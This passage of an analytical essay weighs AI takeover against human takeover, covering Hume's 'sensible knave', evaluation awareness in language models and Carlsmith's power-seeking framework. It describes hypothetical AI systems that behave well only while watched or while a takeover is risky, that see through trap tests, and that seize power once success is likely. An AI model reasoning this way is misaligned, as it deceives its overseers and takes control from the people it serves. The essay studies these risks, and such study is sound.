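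One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued, much as Mallen and Shlegeris did, that a capable system's good behaviour in training is no evidence of its values. Another argued that AI systems are much more likely than people to cause human extinction, because hardly any competent person wants that, while an AI system with strange aims might cause it as a side effect.

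A third commenter replied that a dictator who no longer needed people's help might also replace most of humanity. Others thought that even a cruel dictator would want people around to love, fear or admire him. If people survive, they may have a chance to recover, whereas extinction is permanent. That is a strong reason to fear an AI takeover more than a human one, even if a typical human usurper would be crueller.

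### Who would be in a position to try?

Davidson's expectation of dark traits fits people who have spent years fighting rivals for control of a party or an army. But someone who used AI to seize power might be an executive or engineer who could give a leading model secret instructions. Getting such a position may depend less on political ruthlessness and more on technical skill, or on having joined the right company early.

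To seize power, a person with access must also decide to try. Suppose a ruthless person with access has a 20% chance of trying, and anyone else has a 0.1% chance. If 10% of the people with access are ruthless, they make up 96% of those who try. If only 1% are ruthless, attempts are about seven times rarer, but ruthless people still make up 67% of those who try.

Security at AI companies also affects who gets access to powerful systems. One commenter pointed out that if a company poorly protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a powerful system may end up with whoever is willing and able to break into large companies or governments. Good security would keep out thieves, but it wouldn't keep a ruthless executive at the company from getting access.

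Coldness towards colleagues seems to have held disagreeable people back at work. In Anderson's study, it cancelled out what they gained from intimidation. AI could also remove this obstacle, because a plotter with a workforce of obedient AI systems needs colleagues much less.

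## Would a cooperative disposition last once power is secure?

An AI system that cooperated throughout its rise to power may have done so because it calculated that cooperation was to its advantage, because it learned the habit in training, or because it cared about the people it helped. Among agents of similar strength, all three motives lead to much the same considerate behaviour. They lead to different behaviour once a system is so strong that it loses nothing when cooperation breaks down.

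### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the hospital group's buying agent has paid every supplier on time for three years, and nobody can now replace it. It then faces three new situations:

- It could pay a supplier late and keep the interest, and the supplier could do nothing about it.
- A flood closes the only factory that makes a certain drug, and none of the agent's rules covers this.
- The agent always pays invoices in the order they arrive. This month, that would bankrupt a small insulin maker whose invoice came last.

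| Why the agent cooperated | Paying late | The flood | The insulin maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Pays late | Does whatever benefits the agent most | Lets it fail, unless the agent needs it |
| Habit | Pays on time | Hard to predict | Follows the rule and lets it fail |
| Care | Pays on time | Looks for another way to treat the patients | Breaks the rule and pays it first |

Care for others and a stable habit of cooperating both count as cooperative dispositions, because neither depends on observers, punishment or repayment. But a habit is reliable only in familiar situations, and a system with great power will face many that its training didn't include.

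Care adapts better, though much depends on what the system cares about. If it wants people to be satisfied, it could change them to make them easier to satisfy. Care can also be a reason to seize power. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that the usual arguments for expecting an AI takeover apply even to a system whose long-term goals are exactly right, since power would help it achieve them. People might be well off after such a takeover, but they would no longer be in charge.

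### The sensible knave

Hume described a calculating agent, the "sensible knave", in the same 1751 book that discusses justice between unequal creatures. The knave agrees that honesty is usually the best policy, but thinks the wisest person "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

The better a knave is at judging when it can cheat unnoticed, the less a clean record helps you distinguish it from an honest agent. Suppose you think an agent is equally likely to be honest or a knave, and you then watch it behave well 1,000 times. If a knave would misjudge the situation and cheat in front of you on average once in 1,000 occasions, it has a 37% chance of producing that record, so the probability that the agent is a knave falls from 50% to 27%. If a knave would make that mistake only once in 100,000 occasions, the probability stays just below 50%.

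Hume admitted that it would be hard to find an answer that the knave would accept. He offered three considerations:

- Honest people hate treachery too much for any profit to outweigh it, and they value a clear conscience.
- Knaves plan to cheat in moderation, then give in to some temptation and lose everyone's trust for good.
- Even a knave who never gets caught has given up self-respect in exchange for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

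The point about temptation is weakest when applied to a powerful AI system. Such a system might make fewer mistakes than a human knave, and losing people's trust hardly matters to an agent that no longer needs them. The other two points assume that the agent already dislikes cheating or values its own integrity. Hume accepted that someone who feels no such reluctance has lost a considerable motive for virtue, and that we should expect them to act accordingly.

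People can try to expose a knave by offering it a chance to cheat that looks safe but isn't. This works only if the knave doesn't suspect a trap. Suppose it would gain 10 units by cheating and lose 1,000 if the offer were a trap. It would cheat only if it thought the chance of a trap was below about 1%. If the prize were 100,000 units, it would cheat unless it was about 99% sure of a trap. An agent could therefore resist every small temptation its developers arranged and still seize control when it had a real chance.

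Language models can often tell when people are testing them, and some behave differently as a result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), summarizing earlier work, notes that the size and even the direction of the effect vary between models. A small, tentative experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when its prompt mentioned a benchmark, while Fable 5.1 barely changed. Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, possibly because the models misunderstood the evaluations' purpose.

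A model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested may have learned that tests call for extra care, so it isn't necessarily pretending to be cooperative. But its developers can't assume that it will keep behaving well once it is sure nobody is checking.

### Could greater ability dissolve values?

If values are rules of thumb for agents that can't work out every case, as Millidge argues, a more capable agent may outgrow them.

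Suppose an agent has 100 chances to steal. In five of them, it would get away with the theft and gain 10 units each time. In the other 95, it would get caught and lose 50 units each time. If the agent judges 90% of cases correctly, it gains 45 units from the safe thefts but loses 475 through its mistakes, so it does better by never stealing. Once it judges more than about 99% of cases correctly, it does better by deciding case by case.

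Power lowers that threshold. If other people can make a thief lose only 5 units, an accuracy of a little over 90% is enough. A calculating agent therefore has less use for the rule as it becomes more capable and harder to punish. Millidge acknowledges that such an agent might calculate that it should never cheat.

Greater ability threatens a value only if the agent holds that value for the benefits it brings. Affection may have evolved because friends help one another, yet people often go on loving friends who can no longer help them. An AI system could likewise learn to be honest because training rewarded honesty, then come to care about it for its own sake.

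Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* distinguishes inhibitions that an agent endorses from those it would remove if it could. A person might endorse their refusal to lie but wish they could lose their fear of spiders. People can't easily remove their phobias, but an AI system might be able to retrain itself. A system that had resisted every temptation to lie could then still remove its habit of honesty if it saw the habit as a defect.

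### How strong does an inhibition have to be?

Carlsmith analyses an AI system's decision to seize power as a comparison between its best plan for doing so and its best alternative. The outcome depends on the system's estimate of its chance of success, *p*, and on four features of its motives:

- Satisfaction (S) is how much it values the best option that doesn't involve seizing power.
- Ambition (A) is how much it values the power it would gain.
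- Inhibition (I) is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.
- Failure aversion (F) is how much it dislikes trying and failing.

Carlsmith doesn't reduce this to a formula, but in a simple version the system tries to seize power if:

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

Suppose satisfaction is 40, ambition is 100 and failure aversion is 200. The table shows how strong the system's inhibition must be to stop it.

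| Chance of success | Inhibition needed |
|---|---|
| 80% or less | 0 |
| 90% | 33 |
| 99% | 58 |
| 100% | 60 |

The risk of failure is enough to restrain even a system with no scruples up to an 80% chance of success. As a takeover becomes safer, a stronger inhibition is needed to prevent it. A system with an inhibition of 40 would behave perfectly at a 90% chance of success and seize power at 99%, although its motives were the same throughout. Its good behaviour while a takeover was risky would give no sign that it would seize power once a takeover was safe enough.

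Developers can also change the other terms. If the system's satisfaction rose from 40 to 70, an inhibition of 30 would be enough even if success were certain. So developers can partly make up for an AI system's weak scruples by giving it more of what it wants through legitimate means.

A very capable system also has more plans to choose from, so it may find one that its inhibitions don't cover. If its inhibitions stop it from lying, it might still take control by buying companies or by staying silent at the right moments. Suppose its inhibitions have a 90% chance of ruling out each plan, independently of the others. The chance that it has an acceptable way to take over is then 10% with one plan, 65% with ten, and over 99% with 50.

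Carlsmith thinks classic arguments about AI risk rely too heavily on the assumption that a takeover would be easy. In one well-known example, a system whose only task is to make at least one paperclip takes over the world to check and recheck that it has succeeded. If the attempt carried even a 1% risk that somebody would shut the system down and destroy the paperclip, the plan would look much less attractive. Fairly rough inhibitions against deceiving or harming people might therefore be enough for systems that are not yet powerful enough to take over easily.

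One commenter on Carlsmith's framework argued that seizing power may be irrational even when it is easy. An AI system that wanted paperclips could sell its services, grow rich and buy a vast number of them lawfully, without the waste of a war. In Carlsmith's terms, its satisfaction with this outcome would be high. Another commenter expected satisfaction to be close to zero, because the system's values would hardly overlap with ours. The lawful route also requires people and the system to keep respecting each other's property, and a dominant system would lose little by ignoring people's claims.

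To keep an AI system from seizing power, Carlsmith would rely mainly on its refusal to take certain actions, and much less on its sharing humans' long-term goals. A system with a strict rule against lying would refuse to tell one lie now even if that led it to tell five later. Similarly, a system could refuse to seize power even when it believed the world would be better off if it did. But people also want AI systems to pursue ambitious goals, such as making money for a company over several years, and a system that pursues such a goal hard enough has a reason to look for gaps in its own rules.

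### Does secure power make people kinder?

Secure power removes reasons to do harm as well as reasons to cooperate, so on one optimistic view it would make people better rather than corrupt them.

The argument starts with the reasons past rulers treated people badly. Many feared torture or death if they lost power, and most had rivals. They also needed things that other people had. Russian nobles lived off the labour of their serfs, and some of the worst treatment seems to have come from nobles who faced financial ruin. Rulers also did harm out of ignorance. A Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years.

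Someone who controlled an obedient superintelligence and had no rivals would have none of these problems. They wouldn't need anyone's labour or fear revolt, and they could get honest advice. They could make everyone rich with a single instruction while giving up almost nothing. Most people have some goodwill towards others. Over decades or centuries of safety, with time to reflect and listen to critics, that goodwill might outweigh old grudges and vanities. If so, one secure ruler could be less dangerous than several rivals with powerful AI, because rivalry would sustain the old motives.

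Experiments offer a partial test. The kings in Cox and colleagues' commons game were completely secure, since nobody could respond to what they took. A king could have saved the peasants a dollar between them by giving up 11 cents, yet the kings still took most of the pool. Security wasn't enough to make them kind, even when kindness was cheap. Similarly, some kings in SovSim took most of the pool in the last round for a small gain.

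A defender of the argument could fairly reply that 11 cents is still a price, whereas a ruler with a superintelligence might pay a tiny fraction of a cent, and that the kings had a few minutes to decide rather than decades. The experiments count against the idea that power improves people immediately, but they can't show what centuries of security would do. The kings also showed restraint when peasants had contributed to a common fund, which suggests that a ruler's generosity would depend on whether they thought people deserved it.

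The argument works only if the ruler starts with some goodwill. Hume thought that everyone has a little, "some particle of the dove", and that even if it is too weak to move a finger, it decides between options when everything else is equal. Everything else is nearly equal when a ruler can help others while giving up almost nothing. But a ruler who feels nothing for other people has no reason to help them, however little it would mean giving up.

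Cruelty would also do a ruler almost no harm once machines replaced workers and soldiers, most of whom a tyrant now has to keep alive and fit. One supporter of the optimistic view still puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1% to 10% for the people most likely to gain control. The chance could be higher if contests for power favour callous people, and the evidence on leaders' personalities doesn't settle whether they do. A well-meaning ruler might also make a moral mistake, such as deciding that AI systems can't suffer, and never correct it.

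Nobody becomes completely secure at once. A ruler would first have rivals to defeat and a great deal to lose, and fear does the most harm during that period. Even afterwards, the ruler would be secure only if their AI systems were loyal, and would still have reason to be afraid if they doubted that loyalty.

### Would it do the same for an AI system?

Part of the argument still applies once power is secure. An AI system might deceive its operators because they could shut it down or change its goals. Once they can't, it has less reason to deceive or fight them, but also less reason to help them, so how it treats them depends on the goodwill it already has.

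Almost all humans have some empathy, because they share an evolutionary history. AI systems learn from human writing and from training that rewards helpfulness, which may give them something similar. But an agent that cooperates only out of calculation would have no goodwill to act on once it was secure. A long period of reflection might make its aims more consistent but no kinder. An agent that cooperates out of habit might decide, on reflection, either to keep its scruples or to remove them.

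An AI system may also never have so much that it loses nothing by being generous. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) observes that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. Agents like that soon have more than they can use, so they lose little by sharing the rest, but a system that wants as many paperclips as possible could use every star to make more.

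Such a system could still leave people something. If it valued humanity's survival as much as the paperclips it could make from a thousand stars, it would spare the solar system, but it wouldn't give people a galaxy. A little goodwill could prevent extinction and still leave humans with almost none of the future's resources. That would be far worse than the outcome in the optimistic argument, though far better than the one many people fear.

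### Reasons for restraint that don't depend on kindness

Even a selfish system might hold back if it isn't sure how dominant it is. Suppose it controls 90% of the world's resources, people control the other 10%, and it would lose everything if it tried to take their share and failed. It should leave them alone unless it is more than 90% sure of winning. It might also suspect that its apparent dominance is a test. These doubts protect people best when what they hold is risky to take and worth little to the system. The protection weakens as the system learns more about its strength, and people can't count on keeping it uncertain.

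A system may also expect more capable systems to replace it. If those successors learn how to treat weaker agents partly from its example, it has a selfish reason to treat humans well. For instance, if doing so raised the chance that its successors would treat it well from 50% to 55%, and good treatment was worth 100 units more to it than bad treatment, its expected gain would be 5 units.

Setting a cooperative precedent works only if successors imitate what they see. A successor that calculates its own advantage gains nothing by honouring a precedent set for somebody else, unless it worries about its own successors. A system that designs its successors may also find it easier to build loyalty into them than to set an example. Its example therefore matters most if it can't control what its successors will value but expects them to learn from its record, as today's language models learn from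 human writing.

Finally, a system that dominates Earth might still meet something stronger. Bostrom argues that a "cosmic host" probably exists, meaning one or more beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They could be advanced civilisations elsewhere in a vast universe, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. If these beings share norms, a new superintelligence would have a selfish reason to follow those norms, because the host could affect its interests now or later.

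The host might influence even regions it can't reach. Its members could predict how a distant system behaves and use that prediction to decide how to treat things the system cares about elsewhere. Bostrom expects the host's members to prefer cooperative newcomers, since these would make better trading partners.

It is much less clear that this would protect humans. Nobody knows what the norms are, or whether the host's members agree on any. One way they might weigh different interests, Bostrom writes, is to give more votes to more powerful civilisations. A host with that rule might object if a new superintelligence attacked its neighbours in space, but not if it mistreated the people who built it.

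Bostrom also suggests moral reasons to respect such norms. If the other passengers in a sleeping compartment all want the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to overrule them. But he accepts that a superintelligence would act on moral reasons only if it had moral motives. The selfish reasons may depend on uncertainty that a better-informed system would no longer have. A system that spares people only because something stronger might be watching is still a sensible knave, and it would stop sparing them if it became convinced that nothing stronger was watching.
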